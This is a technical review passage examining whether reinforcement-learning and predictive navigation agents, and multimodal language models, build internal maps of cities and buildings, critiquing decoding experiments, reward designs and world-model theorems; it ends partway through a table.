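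They also plotted the agent's predictions of future reward on 100 trips to St Paul's and 100 to Washington Square. These are the kind of chart described above, but the paper does not compare the predictions with distances by road. Two places on opposite banks of the Thames would make a good test, because only one is on the goal's side of the river, so a prediction based on the street network should differ between them.

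The paper therefore demonstrates competent travel and a rough sense of direction. It does not demonstrate a decodable map of the streets.

Bruce, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2018) obtained a clearer result for position in *Learning Deployable Navigation Policies at Kilometer Scale from a Single Traversal*. They drove a robot once through a university campus, including seven floors of two buildings, and recorded images from its camera. A person marked where the path crossed itself, which turned the recording into a graph of 2,099 places about 1 m apart. A virtual agent then trained on this graph, with an image of its goal as input, a reward of 1 on arrival and no auxiliary loss. The researchers varied the images and made 5% of the agent's forward steps fail to keep it from memorising fixed sequences.

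A linear decoder trained on the hidden state of the agent's LSTM identified the agent's current place about 60% of the time, compared with 0.05% for random guessing. The decoder's confidence also rose over the first steps of an episode, which suggests that the LSTM combined evidence from several views to locate the agent.

Three weeks after the recording, a person steered the real robot according to the agent's choices. The robot reached the goal in 10 of 11 trials, but its successful routes were on average 2.42 times as long as the shortest ones, compared with 1.14 times for the virtual agent from the same starting points. In one example, the decoder's estimate of the robot's location was much less certain than it had been on the recorded data. Bruce and colleagues suggest that people in view and raindrops on the lens made places harder to recognise, which may explain the robot's wrong turns.

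Both decoding experiments lack a safeguard that the building experiments had. A decoder that outputs a place in a particular city has to train in that city, so the decoder itself may learn which views belong to which places. Running the decoder on an untrained memory would show how much it learned, but neither paper reports this control. The 60% figure also measures only whether the agent's memory contains its current location, not whether it contains what is around the corner.

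### Entering an unfamiliar district

General knowledge about cities can help an agent in streets it has never seen. In *DeepNav*, Brahmbhatt and Hays (2017) trained networks to find the nearest church, petrol station, high school, bank branch or McDonald's. They considered reinforcement learning impractical because only about 30 of a city's 100,000 locations would bring a reward. Instead, they calculated the shortest routes with a search algorithm and used them to label about a million images from ten American cities.

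Networks trained on six cities were tested on four others. Their weights could not contain the layout of a test city, because they had not trained on it, and they had no hidden state in which to remember it. When the shortest route averaged 470 m, the best network reached its destination within 1,000 steps in 60% of trials, compared with 40% for a random walk. At 970 m, the figures were 37% and 16%. The network had learned regularities such as that a McDonald's is likely to be in a commercial centre. These help, but much less than knowing the city would. At 470 m, the best network needed 553 steps on average, with failures counted as 1,000, while the shortest route took 19.

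The 2018 courier agent could not do its task in a new district without more training. Mirowski and colleagues first trained it in several parts of Manhattan. They then froze the image network and the policy LSTM, and trained only a new goal LSTM in the Wall Street area. The agent did better the more districts it had already trained in. After training in four, it performed about as well as an agent trained in all five together. Transfer worked less well in the 2019 experiment, where two of the four earlier districts were in Pittsburgh. The agent earned a reward of 541 in Wall Street, compared with 745 after joint training and 782 after training there alone.

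The transfer shows that one replaceable part of the network can hold most of what is specific to a district. It also means the 64 numbers passed to the policy LSTM work the same way in different districts. They may represent the direction to the goal, or an instruction such as "turn left here".

Li, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-View Policy Learning for Street Navigation*, used aerial photographs to prepare an agent for a district whose street-level images it had never seen. The method has three stages:

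1. The agent trains in four districts with both street-level and aerial images. Extra losses encourage the network to represent both views of a place similarly and to choose the same movement from either, and the program randomly switches between the two when it selects the agent's movement.
2. In the new district, the agent practises for 500 million steps with aerial images alone, and only its city-specific LSTM learns.
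3. The agent navigates the new district with street-level images alone.

Without any street-level training in the new district, this agent reached 34.5% of its goals, compared with 10.5% for an agent that had never used aerial images. Its weights therefore contained some knowledge of the district that did not depend on how the buildings look from the street. This knowledge was limited, as the agent's average reward was 29, compared with about 580 after further training at street level. Since longer trips earn more, it probably reached mainly nearby goals. It also learned by practising on aerial images, each covering an area about 100 m wide, rather than by studying a plan of the district.

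### Language models that already know the city

Multimodal language models, which take images as well as text, may know a city's layout without practising there, because their training data include maps, addresses and travel advice. *Can MLLMs Find Their Way in a City?* (Dalal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested this in four cities, with 100 Street View routes of about 2 km in each. The model saw images only at intersections and received no map or directions.

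Each model was tested with a basic prompt and with a fuller system that kept notes on earlier decisions and prompted the model to write down the destination's exact location, the model's own estimated location and walking directions between the two. The table gives success rates for the basic prompt first, then for the fuller system.

| Model | New York | Tokyo | Vienna | São Paulo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
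| GPT-4.1 | 15%, 92% | 5%, 17% | 2%, 32% | 5%, 22% |
| o3 | 48%, 95% | 7%, 27% | 9%, 38% | 6%, 24% |
| GPT-5 | 54%, 94% | 10%, 30% | 11%, 56% | 7%, 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 7%, 32% | 2%, 12% | 0%, 12% | 2%, 9% |

In New York, notes alone raised GPT-4.1's success rate from 15% to 35%. Writing down the destination's address raised it to 66%, and writing full directions raised it to 92%. Dalal and colleagues conclude that the prompts draw out city-scale cognitive maps. The models evidently had useful knowledge that they applied only when prompted.

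In much of Manhattan, however, an address is almost a pair of coordinates. A model that can place its destination on 34th Street can infer from a sign for 14th Street that it has to go 20 blocks north, even without any information about the streets in between. This might explain much of New York's lead, but so might English signs or more text about the city. GPT-5's 56% in Vienna is better evidence of city-specific knowledge, since street names there do not indicate directions in this way. Even so, the model could have had information about a landmark's location but not about the streets that lead to it.

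Comparing the written directions with the real street network would help to settle this, but Dalal and colleagues instead measured whether the agent arrived, how efficient its route was, and how often a decision shortened the remaining walk. They also found that agents sometimes kept to their first plan when new observations contradicted it, and a stored layout is of limited use to an agent that does not correct its estimate of where it is.

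Much of the 2026 work does not require the agent to know the city. According to *WayTrace* (2026), recent urban navigation models carry out one instruction or goal at a time, which a user or another program must supply. Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Foresight for Agentic Reasoning Before Action in Urban Navigation*, added a written memory and generated previews of what the agent would see after a proposed movement. This raised success on unfamiliar routes from 77.8% to 83.4%. But the agents moved along recorded routes, and a movement that ended more than 1 m from any recorded position counted as a failure, so an agent that knew a shortcut could not have taken it.

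Two other benchmarks gave models a map, and the models still performed poorly. *UrbanGround* (2026) placed agents in a three-dimensional model of Hong Kong with an interactive map. The agents could usually recognise what they saw and reason over short distances, but on long trips they made errors that built up uncorrected. *360CityArena* (Watanabe, Miyai and colleagues, 2026) set 175 tasks in Tokyo's Akihabara district. People scored 77.3%, and the best model tested, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored 17.1%. Removing the map that marked the agent's position did not consistently lower the models' scores, and it raised some of them. These models made little use of a map they could see, so we cannot tell from their failures whether they also had one in their weights.

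## What reward alone teaches an agent about space

Many of the agents described so far learned from more than reward. Some learned from labels for position or heading, and the language models had been trained on text about their cities. Wijmans and colleagues gave the blind agent exact position readings but trained it with "nothing other than a reward for making progress towards a goal". There is a general argument that reward can be enough to make an agent remember its surroundings, but some trained agents do not behave as that argument implies.

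### The argument from limited memory

In a partially observable task, the best action may depend on the agent's history H, meaning everything it has observed and done since the start of the episode. A recurrent agent acts on a summary m(H) of this history, its hidden state, so it treats any two histories with the same summary alike. If no action is best after both H and H′, an agent that always acts in the best way must have

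m(H) ≠ m(H′).

The same applies if H and H′ have the same best action now but different ones later, after identical further observations. The memory must preserve every difference that affects the best future behaviour, and can drop the rest.

Suppose the blind agent stands at the same coordinates in two houses, with the same heading, goal and previous action. In the first house, it has already followed the wall north to a dead end. In the second, it found the dead end to the south. It should now go south in the first house and north in the second, but its current observations are identical, so it can distinguish the two situations only by memory. In an unfamiliar building, the agent's position and the blocked routes both affect which way it should go, so rewarding faster arrival encourages it to remember both.

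The same reasoning explains why the memory need not be a full map. If two houses differ only in a bedroom that the agent has left for good, its best behaviour from then on is the same in both, and the memory can treat them as one house. In the dead-end example, a single number meaning "try south next" is enough for the next decision. An agent that expected more goals in the same house would benefit from remembering the bedroom, but a PointGoal episode ends at the first goal. If this argument is right, what the memory keeps should depend on the task, which fits the blind agent's poorer memory for excursions.

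Wijmans and colleagues suggest that the agent forgets excursions because its memory is limited, but it seems more likely that it forgets them because remembering them brings no reward. At the usual 32 bits each, its memory's 3,072 numbers contain 98,304 bits, about ten times the 9,216 needed to store a floor plan of 96 by 96 free or blocked cells. An LSTM cannot use every bit reliably, but with that margin, storage space is probably not the limit.

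A weakness of the argument is that it covers only agents that always act optimally. If forgetting a certain wall adds half a metre to one route in a hundred, the average route is only 5 mm longer, so training gives the agent almost no incentive to remember the wall. The argument identifies what is worth storing, but an algorithm such as PPO still has to discover how to store it, and may fail to do so even when the memory would help a great deal.

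### Changing how much an agent can see

In *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability*, Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues (2025) compared the same network trained with different amounts of vision in a simulated T-maze modelled on an experiment with rats. This setting is much simpler than those in the studies of camera agents, which did not make this comparison.

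The agent started at the north or south end of a corridor, passed cues that identified its starting point, and chose an arm at the junction. Under one rule, the reward was always to the agent's right. Under the other, it was always in the same arm, so the correct turn depended on where the agent had started. Always turning right was correct in three of the four combinations of rule and starting point.

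One agent had a recurrent unit (a GRU) and the other had only feedforward layers, which retain nothing between steps. Both learned from reward to estimate the value of each action. When they could see the whole maze, both agents learned all four combinations. When they could see only part of it, the recurrent agent still learned all four, but the feedforward agent defaulted to turning right. This is good evidence for the first step of the argument, that memory becomes necessary when the current observation leaves out something relevant.

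Pedamonti and colleagues also measured how much each unit's activity revealed about the agent's location. This spatial information was highest in the recurrent agent with the limited view, whose units were active in compact areas of the maze. The same network trained with a full view had significantly less. Both agents had the same reward and network design, so the limited view changed how the network represented space.

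However, the task required the agent to remember only whether it started in the north or the south. The maze's shape never changed during training, so the agent could store it in its weights. Location in a corridor also correlates closely with the number of steps taken, so a unit that tracks elapsed time may appear to track place. The experiment links limited vision to spatial coding, but the agent never had to remember an unfamiliar layout.

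### A theorem about world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a more general result in *General agents contain world models*, for any sufficiently capable agent regardless of its design or training. They assume an environment with finitely many states and at least two actions, in which every state can be reached from every other. Action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. The agent observes the full state and chooses its actions deterministically.

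The agent must be able to pursue many goals. A goal can be a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching the kitchen and then the hall, or a choice between several sequences. For every such goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The theorem states that one can then calculate an estimate P̂ of each transition probability from the agent's choices alone, with an error of at most

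|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The proof relies on having the agent choose between two bets. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes. The agent's goal is either to turn left first and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or to turn right first and then have it open more than k times. A competent agent turns left when k is well above 70 and right when it is well below. An experimenter can estimate the probability that the door opens by varying k and recording where the agent's choice changes. This goal has 201 subgoals, one for the first turn and two for each push. With δ = 0.1, the estimate is off by at most 0.05.

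Richens and colleagues use "world model" to mean these transition probabilities, as distinct from a representation of the current state. According to the theorem, the policy as a whole, including its weights, contains this information. The theorem is therefore most informative about agents in familiar surroundings, such as the blind agent that trained in a single house.

The theorem does not cover the blind agent in new houses, because that agent cannot observe the full state. PointGoal navigation also lacks the variety of goals that the theorem requires. Reaching one point is a single subgoal, and the theorem gives no useful bound for n = 1. The theorem also does not require short routes, because a goal to reach a place eventually has no deadline, so a Bug algorithm that always arrives counts as perfect even if it takes long detours.

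*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random. If δ is below 1/2, an agent that chooses at random must still favour the better bet whenever the difference is large enough, so what it knows can still be inferred from its choices. In the door example, the error bound rises from 0.05 to about 0.07. Cifuentes also shows that the agent only has to master bets between two sequences, not every goal of a given depth.

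This removes the most obvious obstacle to applying the theorem to navigation agents, but the environment must still be connected. An environment made up of hundreds of separate houses does not meet this condition, because no series of movements leads from one house to another. If the theorem is applied to each house separately, the agent must do nearly as well as the best policy for that house, even on bets that its first action decides, and an agent new to the house cannot know which way to bet. The theorems support the claim that broad competence in a familiar place requires knowledge of it, but they do not prove that an agent's hidden state must contain the layout of a house it has just entered.

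### What the blind agent's reward contains

The blind agent's reward was far from sparse. Let d_t be the length of the shortest walkable route from the agent to the goal at step t. Each movement earned

r_t = d_t − d_{t+1} − 0.001,

and a successful stop earned 2.5.

Suppose the goal is 4 m due east of the agent, and a wall halfway there has its only opening 6 m to the north. The shortest route is 12.65 m long. A 0.25 m step north shortens it by 0.24 m, while the same step east shortens it by only 0.07 m, so the path-distance reward favours heading for the opening before the agent has touched the wall. A reward based on straight-line distance would instead give 0.25 for the step east and about -0.01 for the step north.

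However, the blind agent could not access this information as it walked because, unlike the city courier, it did not receive its previous reward as an input. The training program used the reward only to update the agent's weights after each batch of steps. The agent therefore could not find an opening by following rising rewards, even during training, and there was no reward at all in the test houses.

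The path-distance reward could train the agent's weights to use memory in houses generally, and it makes a useful memory much easier to discover than a reward given only on arrival. If the agent remembers that it has already followed a wall to a dead end, it can turn the other way, and its path-distance reward improves within a few steps. With a reward only on arrival, the benefit might come hundreds of steps later, mixed with the effects of many other choices.

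The reward also affects the network through the value estimate, its prediction of future reward. Both this estimate and the choice of action come from the LSTM's output. Ignoring the discount and the small penalty per step, the rewards for progress on a successful trip add up to the length of the shortest route from the agent's current position. The network therefore learns to estimate roughly how far it still has to walk around the walls as it learns to predict its future reward. The discount makes nearby progress count for more, but the prediction target still depends on the layout.

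The reward is only one number per step, far less information than a floor plan contains. Wijmans and colleagues used no mapping labels or auxiliary tasks, as they say, but learning from reward in their experiment included learning to predict a quantity that the simulator had calculated from the floor plan.

The reward gives the agent little direct incentive to take short routes. If the goal is 10 m away, an agent that reaches it in 100 steps receives a total reward of about 12.4, compared with about 12.1 for one that takes 400 steps. The agent loses reward for every metre a detour adds to the remaining route, but regains it on the way to the goal. Most of the incentive comes from the discount factor of 0.99, which reduces the value of the final reward of 2.5 to 0.92 after 100 steps and to 0.04 after 400.

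Wijmans and colleagues do not report results for a blind agent rewarded only on arrival, so it is unclear whether one would remember as much. Bruce and colleagues' campus agent did learn to locate itself with such a reward, but it could recognise places from images and had only one campus to learn.

### A forager that did not learn its position

The clearest evidence that reward can fail to produce even a memory of position comes from *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*. Its agents live in ForageWorld, a grid of 96 by 96 cells with a new layout in every episode. They have to find cows and lakes, avoid predators and sleep when tired. An agent sees the 9 by 11 cells around it and its own bodily state, but never its coordinates. At each step it earns

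0.1 × (1 + sign(health − 5) + sign(food − 5) + sign(drink − 5) + sign(energy − 5)),

which is 0.5 when all four levels are above 5 and 0.3 when one has fallen below. Nothing in this formula refers to a place.

The agents had a 512-unit GRU and trained with PPO for 3 billion steps. In a new arena, they first explored in widening loops around the start and later returned to food patches by direct routes. Across 7,978 choices by five agents, they preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more cows, and they avoided patches where they had met predators. Agents without recurrence did much worse and often got stuck in small loops.

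A linear decoder could predict an agent's position 50 to 100 steps into the past and future better than chance. The researchers conclude that planning-like behaviour can arise "purely through emergent dynamics", without an explicit memory module or world model. However, these agents had also trained with an auxiliary loss that used position labels to teach the network to output its x and y coordinates relative to the start. Without this loss, decoding fell to chance. The researchers acknowledge that the agent apparently could not encode its position using the PPO objective alone, which substantially qualifies their claim about emergence.

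The predictions of future positions are also weak evidence of planning, because a decoder could predict some of those positions from the current position alone, as with the blind agent's past positions. For example, an agent near the northern edge of the arena is likely to be further south 100 steps later, regardless of any plan.

Without the position loss, performance fell in large arenas but not in small ones. Knowing its position would therefore probably have helped the agent earn more reward in large arenas, but training on reward alone did not teach it to encode its position in a form the decoder could read. This exposes a gap in the argument from limited memory, because an agent may not learn to store information that would be useful to it.

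The agents trained without the loss moved much like the others, so they may have remembered places in a form that a linear decoder misses. The table compares this experiment with the one on the blind agent.

| | Blind agent | ForageWorld agent |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Exact reading at every step | No reading; labels in the main version |
| Sight of surroundings | None | 9 by 11 cells |
| Reward | Progress along the shortest route to a given point | Health, food, drink and energy |
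| Consecutive steps in a training batch | 256 | 64 |
| Decoder for earlier positions | Two hidden layers | Linear |
| Earlier positions decoded without position labels | Yes | No better than chance |

The difference in inputs probably explains much of the conflict. The blind agent only has to retain the position readings it receives, whereas the forager has to learn path integration before it has any position to retain. The forager can also see food and water when they are close, so it may only need to find its way back to a patch approximately, especially in a small arena.

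The reward probably matters too. In PointGoal navigation, an agent that misjudges its position soon heads the wrong way and earns less, whereas the forager earns the same wherever it eats. Datta and colleagues' agents without a position sensor support this explanation, because they apparently learned rough path integration from a reward based on path distance, without position labels.

The forager also has to learn from delayed rewards. Expert agents ate about once every 95 steps, but each training batch contained only 64 consecutive steps. Recurrent networks trained this way usually receive error signals only from within the same batch. If remembering a patch leads to food 95 steps later, the signal may never reach the step at which the network should have stored the patch. Value estimates can carry some of the information across batches, but only once they are accurate. Training on longer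 batches, still without the position loss, would test this explanation.

### When the memory is built in

The forager's network had to learn both what to store and how to keep it. Lin and colleagues gave their agent a built-in way to keep information, a memory modelled on the hippocampus with 16 chains of 71 units. When a visual feature is strong enough, it activates the first eight units of its chain, and this activity moves one unit along at each step. An active unit near the end of a chain therefore indicates that the agent saw a certain feature about 60 or 70 steps ago. The chains stay fixed during training, while the agent learns from reward which features should start them and how to act on their activity. It receives no position labels, although its image-processing network comes from an earlier agent.

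After training in one maze, many units in the chains were active mainly in particular areas, like place cells. The 16 features also became more distinct, responding to different parts of the maze. To test whether the agent relied on spatial information, Lin and colleagues shuffled the output weights of units in the layer that reads the chains. Shuffling the weights of the 32 units with the most spatial information reduced the success rate by 4.9% and lengthened the average trip from 1,065 to 2,794 frames, while shuffling those of the 32 with the least had no effect.

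Reward can therefore produce a useful spatial code when the network already has a way to preserve what it has seen. When visual signals were rare and strong, the agent with chains reached its goal in 86% of episodes, compared with 56% for one with an LSTM. With the full visual signal, the LSTM agent did better, succeeding in 93% of episodes compared with 71% for the agent with chains. The units of that LSTM were not active in compact areas, so the agent could navigate the maze well without units that resemble place cells.

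The areas in which the chain units were active also depended on the agent's habits. A unit that becomes active 50 steps after the agent passes a landmark marks a particular place only if the agent usually takes the same route from there. Lin and colleagues note that late activity in a chain is informative only when the agent has settled into consistent paths. Such a code can look like a map when its activity is plotted by location, even though it records how long ago the agent passed a landmark on a familiar route.

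## What prediction adds to reward

Rewards may be delayed, but a new observation arrives at every step, and a network can learn by predicting it, without a goal or labels. An observation also carries far more information than a reward, since even a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels contains 12,288 numbers. Several groups have trained networks this way and then decoded position, and sometimes layout, from the networks' memories.

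### Two corridors that look alike

Suppose a hall has two identical-looking corridors, each 20 steps long. The left one leads to a room with white walls and the right one to a room with black walls. Inside a corridor, a network that receives only the current image cannot predict which room comes next. If the agent takes both corridors equally often and training penalises squared error, the network's best prediction is grey, which is 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Its squared error is then 0.5², or 0.25, each time. A network that remembers which way it turned in the hall can reduce this error to zero.

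The argument from limited memory also applies to prediction, except that the memory now has to distinguish two histories if the same actions would lead to different observations after each. For example, if two rooms with differently coloured walls are both dead ends and the goal is elsewhere, the colour matters for predicting observations but not for getting reward.

In this example, the network only has to remember a single turn, which is a piece of a route and not yet a position. A building with many lookalike places would require many such facts, and the agent's position summarises them compactly. Gornet and Thomson (2023), in *Automated construction of cognitive maps with visual predictive coding*, show how a network could use it. In simplified form, if x is the agent's current position and heading and x′ the next,

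P(o_{t+1} | o_1, …, o_t) = Σ P(x | o_1, …, o_t) · P(x′ | x) · P(o_{t+1} | x′),

where the sum runs over all possible x and x′. The network estimates where it is from the images so far, works out where it will probably be next, and predicts the view from there. This shows that an estimate of position is useful for prediction, but a network might also predict well in some other way.

The formula treats the view from each place, P(o_{t+1} | x′), as known. If the building is always the same, the weights can store these views and the network only has to keep track of its position. In an unfamiliar building, it also has to remember what it has seen and where, so its memory must include the layout.

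### A map from images alone

Gornet and Thomson tested the idea in a Minecraft landscape of 40 by 65 units, with a forest, a cave and a river. A program moved the agent along direct paths between random places, so the network neither chose the movements nor received a reward. The network learned to predict the next image from the preceding ones, which it combined using attention instead of a recurrent hidden state.

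A decoder could then estimate the agent's position from the predictive network's internal numbers with an average error of 5.0 units. For comparison, the researchers trained an autoencoder, which compresses a single image and reconstructs it. In 80% of cases, the error was below 7.3 units for the predictive network and below 13.1 units for the autoencoder.

Their second environment resembles the two-corridor example. A circular corridor ran through five rooms, two of which were red and looked identical. The average position error was 0.07 units with the predictor and 5.0 with the autoencoder, whose decoder confused the two red rooms.

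Gornet and Thomson conclude that prediction is necessary for mapping places that look identical. They prove that no decoder can recover position from a single image if two places produce the same image. However, this proof concerns the network's input, not its training target, and would apply equally to a network that predicts the next image from only the current one. A fairer comparison would give an autoencoder the same sequence of images as the predictor. The experiment shows that the predictor used its history to locate itself, but it doesn't show that prediction is the only training target that could produce this ability.

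*A 3D Isovist World Model* (2026) reports a related effect on a larger scale. It describes a network that predicts the shape of the open space around a moving viewer. The network's internal numbers came to reflect which city the viewer was in, although no training target concerned the city. Knowing the city is much coarser than knowing a position within it, and the network's designers also built in an explicit map of its surroundings.

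### Predicting further ahead

In the corridor example, only one of the 20 next-step predictions is about the room at the end. The other 19 are about more corridor, which the network can predict from the current image alone. The network therefore has to remember its turn for 19 steps before that memory improves a prediction. If it instead has to predict the view 20 steps ahead, all 20 predictions are about the room.

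*Neural Predictive Belief Representations* (Guo, Azar and colleagues, 2018) compared short and long predictions in simulated three-dimensional environments. A GRU received the images and actions produced by a program that chose movements at random. One version of the network had to predict the next image. The others used contrastive prediction, in which the network had to tell a true future observation from one picked at random from the training batch. The table gives the decoders' losses for three of the five versions (lower is better). Both contrastive versions shown also received the actions that led to the future observation.

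| Training target in the experiments by Guo and colleagues | Current position, maze | Current position, hilly terrain | Earlier positions, hilly terrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next image | 0.178 | 1.831 | 0.405 |
| Contrastive, 1 step ahead | 0.638 | 3.348 | 0.414 |
| Contrastive, up to 30 steps ahead | 0.182 | 1.589 | 0.344 |

Contrastive prediction one step ahead did badly, probably because the network could usually reject a random image without knowing the agent's exact position. Predicting further ahead removed most of this weakness. Each figure comes from only two training runs, and the decoders also received the agent's starting position and heading. The comparison has no untrained network, so it shows which targets work better but not how much of the position information comes from training.

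Another experiment reversed the corridor problem. The agent started in one of two parallel hallways that it could not tell apart, and this time the decoder did not receive the starting position. The decoded probabilities covered both hallways until the agent came near an exit and could see out, and then narrowed to the correct one. The hidden state therefore reflected the uncertainty as well as the most likely position.

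Networks trained by prediction can also be selective about what they remember. In a small room with two objects in random places, the hidden state encoded an object's position only while the object was in view. Guo and colleagues then changed the room so that touching an object sent the agent back to its starting point. For the contrastive network with long predictions, the loss for decoding the objects' positions fell from 0.164 to 0.086, and the network now retained the positions after the agent turned away. The positions were worth remembering because touching an object could suddenly change the whole view. The blind agent's poorer memory for excursions is similarly selective, but it depends on what affects reward rather than what affects future images.

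### A layout that changes in every episode

The maze in these experiments stayed the same, and the terrain came from a fixed set, so the networks could store the layouts in their weights. *Shaping Belief States with Generative Environment Models for RL* (Gregor, Rezende and colleagues, 2019) prevented this by generating a new city of coloured blocks for every episode. A program walked between random places, and a recurrent network received its images and actions.

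The agent's memory was trained with a second network, which started from a copy of the agent's hidden state and then received only the agent's subsequent actions. It had to predict the image the agent would see several steps later. Because it received no new images, any information about the city had to come from the copied hidden state.

A separate decoder could draw a top-down map from the agent's hidden state. New buildings appeared on the map when the agent saw them and usually stayed there after it turned away. The number and colours of the buildings varied at random, so the decoder could not infer them from general knowledge, as it could infer that a corridor in a house has a second wall. This is clearer evidence of a remembered layout than the floor plans decoded from the blind agent, but the task was also easier because the agent could see buildings from a distance.

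Contrastive prediction was the training target that gave the most accurate positions, but it gave poor maps. Gregor and colleagues suggest that precise positions helped the network distinguish moments within an episode, but that it could tell cities apart without a map. The best maps came from combining an additional memory with a generative model, which represents a range of possible images instead of a single average. When this combination predicted up to 12 steps ahead, the squared error of its decoded maps was about 117, compared with about 160 for a contrastive network that predicted one step ahead.

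Gregor and colleagues argue that next-step prediction is often too weak because the last few images almost completely determine the next one. They found that predicting the next frame might be enough for position and heading, but not for a consistent map of a new city. This is compatible with the results of Gornet and Thomson, who decoded position in a fixed landscape.

### Adding other targets to reward

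An agent can also learn from reward and other targets at the same time. In *Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) trained agents with colour cameras in mazes with fixed layouts. One auxiliary loss trained the agent to estimate the depth of the current scene, and another trained it to detect loop closures, which are returns to a place it had visited earlier in the episode and then left. Neither target is a future observation, and the loop closure labels came from positions calculated by adding up the agent's velocity over time.

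The table shows how often a linear decoder identified the agent's location in three of the mazes. The goal moved between episodes in all three.

| Agent in the experiments by Mirowski and colleagues | Small maze, 50 locations | Large maze, 135 locations | I-shaped maze, 77 locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | 51.1% | 33.4% | 87.8% |
| Two LSTMs, extra inputs and depth loss | 85.5% | 72.4% | 62.3% |
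| The same with a second depth loss and loop closure | 83.7% | 81.5% | 61.0% |

We cannot attribute all of the improvement in the first two mazes to the auxiliary losses, because the agents with these losses also had a second LSTM and received their velocity, previous action and previous reward. Velocity alone could make position much easier to track. Mirowski and colleagues do not report the decoder's accuracy for an agent with the larger network and extra inputs but no auxiliary loss.

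In the large maze, the area under the learning curve, which reflects how quickly an agent learned, was 37 without an auxiliary loss and 82 with the depth loss. Part of this gain may have another cause, because the agent without an auxiliary loss was trained as if a 10-point goal and a 1-point apple were equally valuable. Another agent was trained with the same treatment of rewards but also had to predict its reward, and it reached 68. This is better evidence that an additional target helped, even though predicting reward doesn't require describing the scene.

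The order in the table was reversed in the I-shaped maze. The agent with the depth loss scored 269 points, compared with 203 for the plain LSTM agent, but its position was harder to decode. Opposite arms of the maze required the same sequence of turns, and Mirowski and colleagues suggest that the better agents did not need to distinguish them. In a related agent, they found that the LSTM that chose the movements had similar states for opposite arms. Reward may therefore lead a network to treat two places alike even when other losses also encourage it to represent space.

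Gregor and colleagues trained one hidden state by both prediction and reward. Adding prediction helped the agents learn several navigation and building tasks faster. However, the error of the decoded maps varied considerably during training, and predicting further ahead improved the maps without improving the agents' performance. In some tasks, the agents may not have needed a map because they could see landmarks on the horizon.

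The paper lists three possible reasons why adding reinforcement learning made the maps worse or harder to decode. The reward updates may have changed the hidden state directly, the agent's changing behaviour may have altered the images available for prediction, or the network may have kept changing how it encoded information faster than the decoder could adapt. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

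### What self-motion adds when places look alike

Images can leave an agent's position ambiguous even when it remembers several of them. Information about its own movements can help, because the agent moves differently to reach each of two identical rooms. *Self-motion as a structural prior for coherent and robust formation* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds this information to a visual predictor based on Gornet and Thomson's.

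They first trained a separate network to path-integrate, using simulated place-cell activity as labels, and then froze it. While the visual network learned to predict images, it also had to match the position code that this path integrator calculated from the agent's velocity. The combined loss was

L = L_image + λ L_position,

where λ determines how much the position code counts. After training, the visual network no longer needed the path integrator.

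One of the test environments had two visually identical rooms. The table shows how much the errors fell compared with prediction from images alone.

| Environment | Next-image error, velocity as an input | Next-image error, path integrator | Position error, path integrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two identical rooms | 43.0% | 41.8% | 14.1% |
| Indoor space with changing light | 14.4% | 14.0% | 5.1% |
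| Forest, cave and river | 12.7% | 14.7% | 16.0% |

Giving the network its velocity improved the predicted images about as much as the path integrator did. But velocity did not consistently make position easier to decode, and in some environments it increased the position error, so better prediction does not guarantee a better map. Yu and colleagues also measured how well neighbouring places stayed neighbours in the network's internal code. By one measure, the path integrator improved this by 2.9% in the identical rooms and by more than 9% in the other two environments.

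These results support using self-motion where images are ambiguous, but image prediction alone did not produce the improvement. The path integrator had learned from position labels, and the visual network then learned to reproduce its output. The output of a fixed path integrator is a more demanding training target than raw velocity because it gives a position instead of separate movements.

In a test with a four-legged robot, the network trained with the path integrator found the nearest landmark in 9 of 10 trials, compared with 4 of 10 for the network without it. The robot matched its current internal code to stored codes for four landmarks and then followed prepared waypoints, so the test measured whether it could recognise where it was but not whether it could plan a route.

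*Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) extended prediction to teams of agents that search a maze for a hidden target. Each agent has a camera and sends short messages meant to reduce the other agents' uncertainty. When the limit on communication fell from 128 to 4 bits per step, the team's success rate fell from 73.5% to 64.4%, while the success rate of a team that broadcast everything fell from 67.6% to 28.6%.

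Only some of the system's spatial representations emerged. An LSTM that had to predict an agent's future position and heading from its velocity developed grid-like units, and a network that had to predict the future states of an agent and its partner developed units tuned to the partner's location. Nobody assigned these roles to individual units, but the quantities the networks had to predict were already spatial. The top-down map that the agents build and share was designed. A dedicated network draws it from camera images, and the path integrator's output determines where each new piece goes. Without the path integrator, the maps were fragmented and distorted. The team's success is therefore weak evidence that prediction would produce a shared map in an ordinary hidden state.

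### The effect of the agent's own behaviour

An agent that learns from reward changes the data it learns from. As it improves, it takes shorter routes, enters fewer side rooms and sees less of the building. A predictor that follows random trips keeps seeing all of it. If the predictor learns a better map, the reason may be its training target or its wider experience.

In *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations*, Shilova, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026) kept the target the same and varied the behaviour. Their agent moved through a tree-shaped maze with 127 places and a reward at the end of one branch. At each step, a recurrent network received the agent's current place and intended action, and predicted the next place and the chance of a reward there.

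The agent normally explored by favouring actions it expected to be most informative. At each exploratory step, it switched with probability p to seeking reward. It then followed its current value estimates until it reached the reward, after which it had to explore for at least seven steps. Because one switch could start a long trip, p is not the share of steps spent seeking reward.

With higher values of p, the agents visited less of the maze and learned its connections less accurately. They reached the reward fastest when p was about 0.025 to 0.05. Agents that never sought reward did not return to it deliberately, while those that sought it too often relied on poor estimates of where it was.

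Shilova and colleagues used three measures to examine the network's latent states, the lists of 16 numbers with which it represented each expected transition:

| Measure | Calculation | Better organised when |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial alignment | Correlation between the order of depths in the maze and the order along the main direction of the latent states, for a path that leads steadily in or out | Higher |
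| Transition consistency | Share of a state's nearest neighbours that represent movement in the same direction, in or out | Higher |
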